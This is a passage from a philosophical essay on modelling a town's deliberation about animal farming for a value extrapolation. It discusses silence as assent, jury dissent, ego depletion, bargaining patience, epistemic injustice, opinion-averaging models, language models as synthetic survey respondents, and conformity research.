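1. The learner knows the main alternatives and can state the case for them in a way that their supporters would accept.
2. She gives up beliefs that turn out to be false. Teachers in the model could slip in a harmless error, such as that cows forget their calves within an hour, and then let the pupils watch some cows. This needs no opinion about whether farming is wrong.
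3. She could change her mind without losing her family, her friends or her living.

The second check might miss a pupil who is open-minded about cows' memories but not about the morality of farming. The builder could therefore also give former pupils of both schools, the one that taught cruelty and the one that taught honest care, the strongest objections to what they learned. She shouldn't require them to change their minds, because someone who hears out an argument for torturing animals, explains what is wrong with it and keeps her view is not closed-minded.

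A school could also make its pupils so ready to reject values that they might drop any value at the first clever objection. They would still pass a test that measured only whether they could change their minds, so the test should also measure whether good reasons move them more than bad ones do. But people also learn at home and at school what counts as a good reason. The Azande whom Evans-Pritchard knew would argue critically about any particular piece of magic, but they could not follow him when he questioned magic as a whole, because they had no other terms in which to discuss it. People with different upbringings could expose some of these limits by questioning one another, but not the limits they all share.

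## Agreement reached through fatigue and persistence

At four in the morning, the chair of a town meeting asks whether anyone still objects to a ban on slaughter, and nobody speaks. Four residents who defended farming all evening are now silent, each for a different reason.

| State | Why the resident stopped objecting | Private view of farming | What could revive the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
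| Convinced | A vet heard figures on slaughterhouse injuries that she hadn't known | Changed | Learning that the figures are wrong |
| Deferring | A farmhand trusts the vet's judgement | Changed, on her word | The vet changing her mind |
| Compromising | A farmer accepts the ban because it starts in ten years | Unchanged | The town bringing the date forward |
| Giving up | A grocer wants to go to bed | Unchanged | A night's sleep |

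An extrapolation should keep the vet's new view. The farmhand's view deserves about as much weight as the vet's judgement, and the farmer's silence shows which terms he can accept. The grocer's silence is not evidence about farming. The states can also change into one another. For example, the grocer may spend the next month persuading himself that he gave in for good reasons.

### Silence as assent

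The French sociologist Philippe Urfalino describes a common way of ending a discussion, which he calls decision by apparent consensus. Someone states a proposal that seems to have support and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the group treats the matter as decided. Nobody counts votes, and a proposal can pass even if some members dislike it, as long as they choose not to oppose it openly.

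People can have sensible motives for letting a proposal pass without objecting. Someone who expects to lose may prefer to avoid a formal defeat, or may think the matter too small to fight over. In the Council of the European Union, ministers often don't record their opposition to a measure they dislike, because voters at home might blame them for losing. Silence can also mean that nobody was paying attention. Wikipedia's silence and consensus page warns about this, and says that a consensus based on silence ends once someone objects. Silence is therefore a reasonable basis for a decision that people can easily reverse, but poor evidence of what they value.

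The political scientist Jane Mansbridge studied a Vermont town meeting and a crisis centre whose staff governed it by consensus. In *Beyond Adversary Democracy* (1980), she argues that seeking unanimity suits small groups whose members want largely the same things. When their interests conflict, the wish for harmony can lead people to hide disagreement. Some of the Vermont townspeople kept quiet or stayed away because they feared quarrels and ridicule. The modelled town has a real conflict of interests, so the builder should be suspicious of an easy consensus there.

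### Jurors who go along

Juries provide the best evidence about groups that have to agree. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, in *The American Jury* (1966), reconstructed the first ballots of 225 criminal juries and found that the first-ballot majority prevailed in about nine cases out of ten. They concluded that the opinions jurors hold before deliberating usually decide the verdict.

Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, found a similar pattern in felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. When a large majority, such as eight of twelve jurors, favoured conviction on the first vote, 89% of juries convicted. When a large majority favoured acquittal, 87% acquitted.

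These figures alone don't show that minorities surrender. If the evidence is strong, most jurors will see this at once, and discussion may give the others good reasons to agree. Waters and Hans had more direct evidence, because 3,497 jurors had reported confidentially after their trials what their verdict would have been if it had been entirely up to them. In 351 cases, about one in ten, the juror's own verdict differed from the jury's. The article's abstract gives the figure as "over one-third of jurors", but the detailed results show that 38% of *juries* had at least one such member.

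Of the 351 dissenters, 82 held out and hung their juries, while 269 went along with the majority. The 269 included 108 jurors who would have acquitted a defendant their jury convicted.

Some of the 269 jurors had probably not given in to the other jurors. Waters and Hans point out that jurors may have reported the view they held before deliberating, or the verdict they would have preferred if the judge's instructions on the law hadn't bound them. A juror who applies a law she thinks unfair is deferring to the law rather than to the other jurors. The jurors who went along also found it harder to decide than the others did and were less certain of their first vote, so many of them may have abandoned only a weak opinion.

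But compared with jurors in the majority, dissenters also thought their juries were less open-minded and more controlled by one or two people. Allies seem to have helped dissenters resist. Half of the hung juries had at least three dissenters, while juries that reached a verdict despite private dissent most often had only one.

### The Allen charge

Some American judges urge deadlocked juries to agree. In *Allen v. United States* (1896), the Supreme Court approved an instruction that jurors in the minority should consider whether their doubts were reasonable, given that so many equally honest and intelligent jurors didn't share them. Under the same instruction, the verdict had to be each juror's own and not "a mere acquiescence in the conclusion of his fellows".

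Supporters of the Allen charge argue that a retrial burdens everyone, and that a juror should take it seriously when eleven sensible people disagree with her. Critics call it the "dynamite charge" and object that it puts a judge's authority behind the majority when the minority is most tired. California's Supreme Court rejected it in 1977, and the American Bar Association recommends wording that asks all jurors to reconsider but not to give up an honest conviction just to reach a verdict. Federal courts still use versions of the charge.

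Disagreement can be evidence, as supporters say, but the shared opinion of eleven jurors is strong evidence only if they formed it at least partly independently. A lone dissenter has good reason to think again if the other eleven reached the same view before speaking to one another, but much less reason if three of them persuaded the other eight. The majority should also explain why it failed to persuade an equally honest juror who heard the same evidence. A builder who wants the residents to take disagreement seriously should therefore ask both sides to reconsider, and show them how opinion was divided before the meeting, when fewer people had influenced one another.

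### What a holdout can do for a group

Persistence sometimes makes a group listen. In the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, one juror gradually persuades eleven others that they have misread the evidence. Such reversals are rare, but discussion also changes individual jurors' minds even when it doesn't change the verdict. In the trials that Waters and Hans studied, 24% of jurors said they had changed their minds during deliberation, and 20% had not leaned either way until then.

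Requiring unanimity gives a majority a reason to answer the people it could otherwise outvote. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington compared mock juries under different voting rules. Juries that had to be unanimous took longer and examined the evidence more thoroughly, while those that needed only a majority tended to stop soon after they had enough votes.

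A unanimity rule lets one stubborn juror wear down the other eleven, who may have jobs and children to get back to. To judge a reversal by the majority, one would have to know whether they changed their votes because they noticed a flaw in the testimony or just because they wanted to go home.

How long people hold out also depends on what the rules let them achieve. Among the dissenters in Waters and Hans's study, 35% of those who favoured acquittal hung the jury, but only 12.5% of those who favoured conviction did. The law may explain some of this difference, because it tells jurors to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. The town has no such rule, but if the builder decided that farming should continue unless everyone agreed to end it, its defenders would have more reason than its critics to hold out.

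### Worn-down resistance

Cholbi (2014) argues in *The implications of ego depletion for the ethics and politics of manipulation* that a manipulator can succeed by exhausting people's resistance. The manipulator doesn't need to lie or threaten if he can arrange for people to use up their self-control before they make the choice he cares about. In Cholbi's supermarket example, a shopper who has decided to avoid chocolate and cigarettes spends an hour comparing prices and labels, then finds chocolate and cigarettes beside the till.

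Brooks (2017), in *Manipulation, character, and ego depletion*, explains that on Cholbi's view the shopper's tiredness produces desires that stop him from recognising his own considered judgement, so he doesn't knowingly choose against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such cases could extend the trickery account of manipulation, since they leave people with intentions that don't reflect their considered values. *Draining the Will to Make the Sale* (2017) compares marketing of this kind to spiking someone's drink. If Cholbi is right, a resident might sincerely support the ban at four in the morning and oppose it again a few hours later.

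Brooks objects that if exhaustion weakens the will, it should make any deliberate action harder, including acting against one's better judgement. The chair's wording would then matter, because a tired resident will tend to do whatever takes least effort. If silence counts as assent, that means agreeing. If the chair instead asked everyone who supported the ban to stand up, tiredness would help the defenders of farming.

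Cholbi based his argument on ego depletion, a 1998 theory that using self-control drains a limited supply of it. Early results supported the theory. For example, Fennis, Janssen and Vohs (2009) reported in *Acts of Benevolence* that agreeing to small initial requests depleted people's self-control, and that this helped explain why they then agreed to a charity's larger request.

Ego-depletion theory has done badly in large replications. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, recall that their own review of published studies found an average effect of 0.62 SD, but that other researchers got a figure close to zero after correcting for bias in the small studies. A replication with 2,141 people in 23 laboratories then failed to find the effect. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, replied that the task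 used to tire participants in that replication, crossing out the letter "e" under complicated rules, lacked two of the three features that made the original task demanding.

*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) tested ego depletion again, using tasks that specialists in the field had proposed. Vohs and Fennis, who had reported the charity experiments, took part. Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, the effect was 0.06 SD and not statistically significant. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of around 0.30 SD.

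When the researchers added back the 30% of participants their rules had excluded, the effect was 0.08 SD and statistically significant. It also seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue, but both findings were exploratory. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, dispute that the study settles whether ego depletion exists.

A builder therefore shouldn't assume that an hour of decisions ups up people's willpower. But these experiments used short tasks, so they can't show that keeping people up all night is harmless. *Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution* reports four preregistered studies, with 686 people in total, in which a much more demanding first task led people to respond on less evidence in a later one. People might also become less cautious in a long meeting, though accepting a ban on slaughter is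 very different from responding too quickly in a laboratory.

The worry about the all-night meeting doesn't depend on ego depletion. A grocer who is wide awake and has perfect self-control may still give in to avoid losing more time to the argument.

### Patience without tiredness

The builder can leave tiredness out of the modelled residents. But those who lose less by waiting will still have an advantage, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining shows.

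Suppose the two camps have to divide a common field between pasture and an animal sanctuary. One side proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or makes its own proposal the next day. They take turns until they agree, with no deadline. Each side prefers to have its land sooner. If a side's patience is 0.95, an acre tomorrow is worth as much to it as 0.95 of an acre today. Both sides reason perfectly and know how patient the other is.

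Call the two sides' patience δ1 and δ2. Let x be the share side 1 gets when it proposes, and y the share side 2 gets when it proposes. Side 1 has to offer only as much as side 2 could gain by waiting a day to make its own proposal, so:

1 − x = δ2 × y

By the same reasoning, when side 2 proposes:

1 − y = δ1 × x

Together these give the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

If the herders have a patience of 0.95 and the sanctuary's supporters 0.8, the herders get 0.20/0.24, or about 0.83 of the field, when they propose first. The supporters get only 0.05/0.24, or about 0.21, when they propose first. Proposing first helps either side a little, but the difference in patience affects the split far more.

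In both cases the other side accepts the first offer because it can already work out that waiting would gain it nothing. An observer would see well-informed people agree calmly and quickly, with no one worn down.

Thinking faster doesn't solve the problem either. If the two sides exchanged proposals a hundred times as fast, but a day's delay harmed each side as much as before, the herders would still get about 81% of the field, whichever side proposed first.

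Being patient doesn't make a side right. The herders may be able to wait because they own other fields, while the sanctuary's supporters may be in a hurry because animals are dying. The supporters would then get a worse deal because the matter is urgent.

The formula describes a compromise over land, and people can accept it without changing their moral views. A builder who records what people believe, instead of what they settle for, can avoid mistaking the herders' patience for a good argument. But the settlement may affect beliefs later, since children who grow up beside a field that is five-sixths pasture may take herding for granted.

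### Ballots, dissent and deadlines

Private ballots before and after the meeting would help distinguish the four states. The first ballot records where people started, so the builder can see who changed sides. In the second, held after everyone has slept, people should be asked whether slaughter is wrong and whether they can live with a ban. The farmer who compromised will answer no to the first question and yes to the second, while the vet will answer yes to both. The farmhand will give the same answers as the vet, so the builder also has to ask for reasons.

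The evidence that secret ballots protect dissenting jurors is suggestive but weak. Of the holdouts, 53% sat on juries that used secret ballots, compared with 47% of dissenters who went along with the verdict and 37% of jurors who agreed with it. Among dissenters who favoured acquittal, those on juries with secret ballots were more likely to hold out. Secrecy may have protected them, but already divided juries may also have been more likely to choose secret ballots.

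If residents had a right to keep dissenting without penalty, nobody would lose customers, friends or sleep by disagreeing. Under a unanimity rule, though, any resident could then block a decision forever, and the existing arrangement would stay. Juries have to accept some version of this problem because a court needs a verdict, but a joint extrapolation doesn't, since CEV leaves options open where people disagree. The builder can record 70 residents on one side and 30 on the other, and let the meeting end. This would reduce the incentive to wear people down but not remove it, because a camp could still gain by leaving its opponents too muddled for their views to carry much weight.

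Abolishing deadlines would prevent either side from giving in because time was running out, but patience would still matter, and the better argument would have no advantage with or without a deadline. The herders got 0.83 of the field in a game with no deadline. If the game instead ended after two proposals, with the herders making the first and neither side getting any land if both failed, the sanctuary's supporters could demand the whole field on the second day. Waiting for that would be worth 0.8 of the field to them on the first day, so the herders would have to offer that much and keep only 0.2.

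The builder also shouldn't limit how often people may raise a subject, because abolitionists had to repeat themselves for decades before many people listened. She can instead wait before recording the result, as she would after a skilled persuader had spoken. The widow's Sunday visitor should stay away for a month before anyone asks the widow what she thinks of dairy farming. He should leave his studies on her table, so that if she returns to her old view, it won't be because she has forgotten the evidence in them.

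## Unequal voice and epistemic injustice

Suppose a slaughterhouse worker tells a town meeting that the stunning equipment often fails, so some animals are conscious when they die. The residents are well rested, have no deadline, and haven't been threatened. They still don't believe him, because he is a recent immigrant and they think people like him exaggerate. Some of them would have changed their minds about farming if a neighbour had told them the same thing.

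In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes testimonial injustice, which happens when a hearer's prejudice leads him to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Fricker's main example is the trial of Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, truthfully denies raping a white woman. The evidence supports him, but prejudice keeps the white jurors from taking his word over hers.

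Fricker's other kind of epistemic injustice is hermeneutical injustice. People suffer it when they lack the concepts to make sense of something important in their own lives, because people like them have had too little part in shaping shared concepts. Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University in the 1970s and quit because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she didn't know how to describe what had happened, so she gave personal reasons for leaving, and the office turned her down. Later she met other women with similar stories, and together they named what had happened to them "sexual harassment".

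Fricker is mainly concerned with the wrong to the speaker, but a filter must address what the hearers miss. The "knew more" condition would repair much of the damage in the slaughterhouse worker's case, because the residents would learn how often the equipment fails. It would have done less for Wood, who already knew what the professor had done. She and the other women worked out the concept by comparing their experiences, much as the freed people's demands had helped form the idea of freedom. This is one of the better reasons for letting the modelled people grow up together.

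### Testimony that people keep to themselves

Kristie Dotson's *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011) describes ways audiences silence speakers. One is testimonial quieting, which occurs "when an audience fails to identify a speaker as a knower" (quoted in The Feminist Wire). Another is testimonial smothering, in which the speaker limits her testimony to what the audience seems able to understand.

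One of Dotson's examples is the writer Cassandra Byers Harvin. A white woman in a library asked Harvin what she was working on, and Harvin said her work was about raising black sons. The woman asked how that differed from raising white sons. Harvin judged from the question and its tone that an honest answer would be wasted, so she made an excuse and ended the conversation.

A herder in the town might similarly talk about prices instead of explaining why her family keeps the day of slaughter as a solemn occasion, because she expects the critics to hear only cruelty. Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, classify smothering as epistemic paternalism, because the speaker limits what her audience can learn, for its own good and without asking. This fits the herder less well if she is mostly protecting herself rather than sparing her listeners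 a misunderstanding.

Private ballots would record the herder's opinion but not the reasons she left out. The builder could instead let her talk to people who have shown that they understand herding, then compare what she tells them with what she told the meeting.

### The case against deliberation

In *Against Deliberation*, the political scientist Lynn Sanders (1997) grants that it seems irrational to oppose settling disagreements with reasons. But she objects that deliberation works only if people already listen to one another as equals, and they usually don't. Some people are better at presenting their case in calm and general terms, and some get more attention whatever they say. Calls to seek common ground can also make a complaint that affects only a few people look selfish. She proposes testimony as an alternative, in which people describe how things look to them, in their own way,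 without having to aim at agreement.

Iris Marion Young wanted to keep deliberation but widen it. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), she points out that people admitted to a discussion can still be ignored, for example when others treat what they say as silly or too emotional. She thinks deliberation needs greeting, rhetoric and narrative as well as argument. In greeting, people acknowledge one another as participants to whom they owe an answer. Speakers use rhetoric to fit tone, images and humour to a particular audience, and it can help them get an issue onto the agenda. Narrative shows outsiders what an experience is like and why it matters. It can also help people name a harm, such as sexual harassment, an example Fricker uses too.

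Deliberative theorists have accepted parts of this. Seyla Benhabib replied that greeting, rhetoric and storytelling belong in everyday conversation, but that laws have to rest on reasons everyone can examine. John Dryzek would admit all three, and argument too, as long as they don't coerce anyone and connect the particular case to something more general. A story about one badly stunned cow would meet the second condition if it bears on how the slaughterhouse treats cows in general.

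Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson defend impassioned speech when nobody would listen otherwise. Their example is a 1993 speech by Carol Moseley Braun, then the only black member of the United States Senate. The Senate had just voted to support renewing a patent on an insignia that contained the Confederate flag. After she spoke angrily about what the flag meant to her, the Senate reversed its vote, 75 to 25.

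A filter against rhetoric would probably remove part of that speech's effect. But Young argues that a cool, detached manner is also a style of rhetoric, and one that educated people find easier to adopt. If the builder discounts the slaughterhouse worker's anger, she should also discount the landowner's composure.

### Who talks, and under which rule

Whether deliberation reduces or reproduces inequality is partly a question of fact. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) tested it with 94 groups of five people. The researchers told each group that its members would earn money for a task, and asked them to choose the most just way to redistribute the earnings. They randomly assigned the number of women in each group and whether it had to decide by majority or unanimously. Each person wore a separate microphone so that the researchers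 could measure their share of the talk, with 20% being an equal share.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: average woman | Majority rule: average man | Unanimity: average woman | Unanimity: average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, women spoke much less than men unless women outnumbered men four to one. Requiring unanimity helped a woman who was alone among men, probably because the others needed her vote. But it also helped a man who was alone among women, and he took up nearly 29% of the speaking time.

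People who talked more were more likely to be voted the group's most influential member, and no woman who was alone in a majority-rule group ever received the most votes. A companion article by Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, adds that women in majority-rule groups with few women faced more negative interruptions and then lost influence, even by their own assessment.

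The pattern remained when the researchers took account of whether a person's opinion matched the majority's, which suggests that the women did not keep quiet just because others had already made their points. The evidence has limits, though. Each combination of rule and gender makeup had only six to ten groups, all the participants were non-Hispanic white people, and nobody moderated the discussions.

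Deliberative polls, which have moderators and balanced briefings, look more equal. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn examined 21 of them, with 2,601 pairings of a small group and an issue. They found no strong or regular movement of opinion towards the views that socially advantaged members had held at the start.

The two results are compatible, because Karpowitz and colleagues measured talk and reputation, whereas Luskin and colleagues measured changes of opinion. Women can speak less than their share without men's views prevailing. Deliberative polls also don't require a group to decide anything, so no side has to win. For the builder, this is some evidence that good moderation can keep inequality from deciding the outcome, but not that everyone spoke equally.

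### Three residents who average their opinions

Even if the builder gave every modelled resident the same speaking time, the listeners would still decide how much weight to give each speaker. A model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974 shows how much these weights can matter.

Three residents, A, B and C, each hold an opinion between 0, "farming animals is acceptable", and 1, "farming animals is wrong". In each round, they hear one another out, and each moves to a weighted average of all three opinions. The weights stay the same from round to round:

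| Listener | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Suppose A starts at 0 and B and C start at 1. After one round, A moves to 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, while B and C each drop to 0.6. After two rounds, A is at 0.28 and B and C are at 0.44. The gap shrinks by the same proportion each round, and all three approach 0.33.

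To find the end point directly, let *a* be A's share of the influence on the final opinion. B and C share the rest. A's influence comes from the weight that A keeps and the weight that the others give to A, so:

*a* = 0.8*a* + 0.4(1 − *a*)

This gives *a* = 2/3. B and C are in the same position, so each has a weight of 1/6, and the final opinion is 2/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.33. With equal weights, the group would have settled at 0.67. Two of the three residents began firmly convinced that farming is wrong, yet the group ends up closer to the opposite view, even though nobody lied or made threats and all three had the same time to speak.

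A has this much influence because B and C give A four times the weight that A gives each of them. Fricker focuses on speakers who get too little credibility. José Medina objects that credibility is comparative, so giving one person too much usually means giving someone else too little. In DeGroot's model this is always true, because each listener's weights must add up to 1.

The builder could reach 0.67 in two ways. B and C could cut the weight they give A to 0.1 and trust themselves more, or A could keep only 0.2 and give 0.4 each to B and C. The builder can't tell from the outcome whether B and C were too deferential or A was too stubborn, so they would have to look at why each person weighted the others' views as they did.

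The model leaves out reasons. In a real discussion, C might make an argument that changes A's mind at once, however little weight A normally gives C. The model therefore applies only to the extent that people respond to one another's standing rather than to arguments.

### When unequal credibility is right

Insisting on equal weights everywhere would be a mistake. Suppose the three residents are estimating how often the stunning equipment fails, and A is an inspector whose errors are typically half as large as the others'. If the errors are independent and don't lean in any particular direction, the most accurate weighted average gives A a weight of 2/3 and B and C 1/6 each, the same weights as in the example above. If the three counted equally, their average would be no more accurate than A's estimate alone.

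The same weights can therefore reflect good sense or prejudice. B and C are right to trust A because she has inspected the equipment, but not because she owns the largest farm. The slaughterhouse worker probably deserves more credibility on this question than nearly anyone else in town, but he gets less.

Whether failed stunning makes farming wrong is a separate question, because of McGrath's point that moral experts are hard to check. On that question, the builder might start by giving everyone's judgment equal weight because nobody has shown that theirs deserves more, though she wouldn't know that everyone judges equally well.

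### What a model should correct

Speaking time is the easiest thing to correct, but equal time does nothing for a speaker whom nobody believes.

To correct unfair judgments of credibility, the builder should hide only facts that have no bearing on a speaker's reliability, such as the doctor's charisma or where the worker was born. If she hid who was speaking altogether, the residents wouldn't know that the worker has a job in the slaughterhouse, which is a good reason to believe him.

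Missing concepts are harder to address, because the builder can't supply a concept that nobody has thought of yet. She can give people with similar experiences time to talk among themselves, as the women who named sexual harassment did. In Karpowitz and colleagues' study, women spoke longer on average in all-female groups than in mixed groups with a female majority. But like-minded groups can polarise, as the ones in Boulder did, so the slaughterhouse workers should later put their conclusions to everyone else.

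Even this may not be enough. According to *Resisting Epistemic Oppression*, Dotson thinks redistributing power can remedy some exclusions from knowledge, but that others come from the shared system of ideas itself. If the whole town assumed that only measurable suffering counts, the herder could speak for a week about owing thanks to an animal and the critics would still take it for sentiment.

The most ambitious correction would remove the prejudice people have already acquired. Suppose a farmer distrusts immigrants, and this has affected whom he befriended, how he voted and how he remembers the closing of the local factory. If the builder deletes only the distrust, the farmer is left with loyalties and memories that no longer make sense to him. If she rewrites those as well, she has replaced much of the man, much as the dean replaced Beth's values, and she would learn from the extrapolation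 what somebody else wants.

If he believes in judging people fairly and would be ashamed to learn that he doesn't, the builder may correct his prejudice, as CEV corrects Fred's hatred. If he is proud of the prejudice, she doesn't have that permission, but she can still show him that the worker's earlier reports were accurate, because the belief that immigrants exaggerate is a factual claim. Fricker's own remedy also doesn't require changing who the hearer is. She thinks a good listener notices that prejudice may be lowering his trust in someone, and raises it to compensate.

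Removing the hearers' prejudice would not undo its effects on the worker. After years of not being believed, he may have learned to say little and to expect, or even want, less. He has also learned how the owners treat people they don't need to please. A builder who gave him a kinder past would remove that knowledge along with his reticence.

### Language models as stand-ins for groups

All of this assumes that the modelled herders and slaughterhouse workers resemble the real ones. Researchers and companies already use language models to answer surveys in place of people, and their results show how modelled people can differ from real ones.

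Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people. They prompted the models to answer as members of 16 groups, such as women and people with impaired vision. For some groups, the answers were closer to outsiders' imitations than to what members wrote about themselves. One model's answer about immigration, written as someone with impaired vision, began with a comment about not being able to see the border. The models also gave a narrower range of answers than people did. To explain these findings, they suggest that text about a group often comes from outsiders and that training rewards the most likely answer. They compare the result to the long history of people speaking for disabled people instead of asking them.

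Those models date from 2023, but newer ones have similar problems. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, gave eleven open-weight models the demographic details of real American survey respondents and eight of each person's earlier answers, then had the models predict the person's other answers. In a survey about economic inequality, the typical model reproduced 42% of the clear differences between groups. It reproduced 76% of those in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in their attitudes. A simple statistical model fitted to other people's answers to the same questions reproduced 92% and 77%.

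The models reversed some differences between groups. Roman Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for ensuring an adequate income in retirement, but seven of the eleven models had atheists saying it more often. In a second survey, on national identity, the errors were worst for ethnic origin.

The researchers also gave the models each respondent's earlier answers paired with a different person's demographic details. The predictions largely followed the demographic details. For example, rich people are 45 percentage points more likely than people on modest incomes to own shares outside a retirement account. With the details swapped, the typical model's predictions differed by 51 points between respondents described as rich and those described as modestly paid, but by only 2 points between respondents who really were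 rich and those who really were modestly paid.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, seem to find the opposite, because their four models exaggerated how strongly identity predicts opinion. In the United States, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but in the models it explained up to 67%, and larger models were no better.

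Part of the conflict may come from the measures. Suppose herders and critics are equally numerous and differ by 4 points on some scale, while members of each group typically differ from their own average by 10. Group membership then explains about 4% of the variation. If a model halves the gap to 2 points but shrinks the spread within each group to 1, membership explains 50%. The groups have become more alike, but each person has also become more typical of his group. This can't be the whole explanation, since Chen and colleagues found that the models widened many gaps too. The models in that study were given only demographic details, without earlier answers, which may explain some of the remaining conflict.

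Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling (2026) summarizes the field similarly: artificial respondents tend to stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent Republicans less well than Democrats. Better methods reduce some of these problems. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a method that came closer to the real spread of answers on two questions about values. But improvement can be uneven. On one measure of agreement with real answers, the best simulator in *Beyond the Mean* (2026) scored 0.86 for independents, 0.73 for liberals and 0.40 for conservatives, although the conservative figure rests on only 215 people and is very uncertain.

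More information about each person may not solve the problem either. Wang, Shan and Ku cite research from the project behind *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which found that models given hundreds of a person's answers responded much like models given only that person's demographic details.

An extrapolation with these faults would commit a kind of testimonial injustice before the meeting began. The modelled herders would say what outsiders expect herders to say, and they would agree with one another too readily. The builder could look for this by swapping labels, as Wang, Shan and Ku did. If a herder's predicted opinions changed as soon as the model called her a city resident, the model would be relying on the label rather than on information about her. The builder could also ask real herders the same questions and compare their answers with the model's. This would only test predictions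 of what herders think now, since nobody can survey the people they would become.

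## Conformity, prestige and other biases in cultural learning

A herder's daughter in the town grows up thinking that keeping cattle is decent work, mostly because the people around her think so. Nobody has to argue for it or threaten her. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson study how this kind of learning spreads ideas through populations. They argue that people copy one another because they can't work out everything for themselves, and that they copy selectively. They call these selective tendencies "biases", but don't mean that copying this way is always a mistake.

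| Bias | Whom or what people copy | Example in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Conformist | The majority, more often than its share of the population would predict | A newcomer eats meat because most of her neighbours do |
| Prestige | People whom others respect | Residents give up meat because the doctor has |
| Payoff | People who are visibly successful | A young farmer takes on the richest herder's methods and opinions |
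| Content | Ideas that are memorable or appealing in themselves | A story about a crying calf spreads faster than a table of injuries |

A young farmer has good reason to imitate everything a rich herder does, because he will pick up whatever makes the herder successful, even if neither of them knows what that is. But he will also pick up the herder's superstitions, and perhaps his opinion that cows feel nothing.

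### The arithmetic of conformity

Conformist copying favours the majority view, while copying people at random doesn't. If 60% of residents think farming animals is wrong, and each newcomer copies one resident at random, about 60% of newcomers will think so too. With conformist copying, more than 60% will.

Boyd and Richerson published a simple model of this in 1985. Let *p* be the share of people who hold a view. Each learner looks at three people, picked at random, and copies them if they all agree. If two of the three hold the view, an unbiased learner adopts it with probability 2/3, and if only one does, with probability 1/3. A conformist bias of strength *D* moves these chances apart, to 2/3 + *D*/3 and 1/3 − *D*/3. Adding up all the cases gives the new share:

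*p*′ = *p* + *D* × *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The last bracket is positive for a majority view and negative for a minority view. With *D* = 0.3, a view that 60% hold rises to 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.614, or 61.4%. A view that 40% hold falls to 38.6%. Each change is small, but after ten rounds the majority has grown from 60% to about 83%.

The formula does not include the merits of the view. Suppose a good argument gives the view an appeal of strength *B*, which adds *B* × *p*(1 − *p*) in each round. The view then grows only if *B* is larger than *D*(1 − 2*p*). *B* must be above 0.06 for a view that 40% of people hold, and above about 0.29 for a view that 1% hold. An early abolitionist could therefore have had an excellent argument and still made no progress among conformists. A builder who leaves this bias in the model will mostly strengthen whichever majority she starts with.

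### Copying for information and copying for acceptance

Someone may go along with a majority because she thinks so many people are probably right, or because she wants them to like her. In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard called these informational and normative influence. An extrapolation has more reason to keep the effects of informational influence, since other people's opinions can be evidence, while normative influence may change only what people say.

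The best-known experiment on conformity involved both. In 1956 the psychologist Solomon Asch reported on 123 male students at three American colleges. Each joined a group of students, usually seven to nine, who were secretly following Asch's instructions. The task was to say which of three lines matched a fourth. In 12 of the 18 rounds, everyone else gave the same wrong answer, off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The student heard nearly all of their answers before giving his own aloud.

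The students gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time in those rounds, compared with less than 1% for 37 others who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's. About 24% of the students were never wrong, while 27% were wrong in at least eight of the twelve rounds. Asch stressed that most answers were still correct. When the majority chose the worse of the two wrong lines, about a fifth of the students' errors were for the other, and he thought some of these were compromises between what the students saw and what they heard.

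In interviews afterwards, some of those who had yielded said they had decided the majority must be right. Others said they had known the correct answer but hadn't wanted to stand out. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* attributes most of the yielding to the wish to fit in, and reports that a single dissenter in the group reduced conformity by about 80%. When Deutsch and Gerard had people answer anonymously, conformity fell but didn't disappear, so the wish to fit in could not explain all of it.

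The effect has replicated well. Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence*, tested 202 students in Bern in 2021 and found an error rate of 33%. When they paid a Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25%. They also cite an analysis of 44 close replications in which the error rate averaged 25%.

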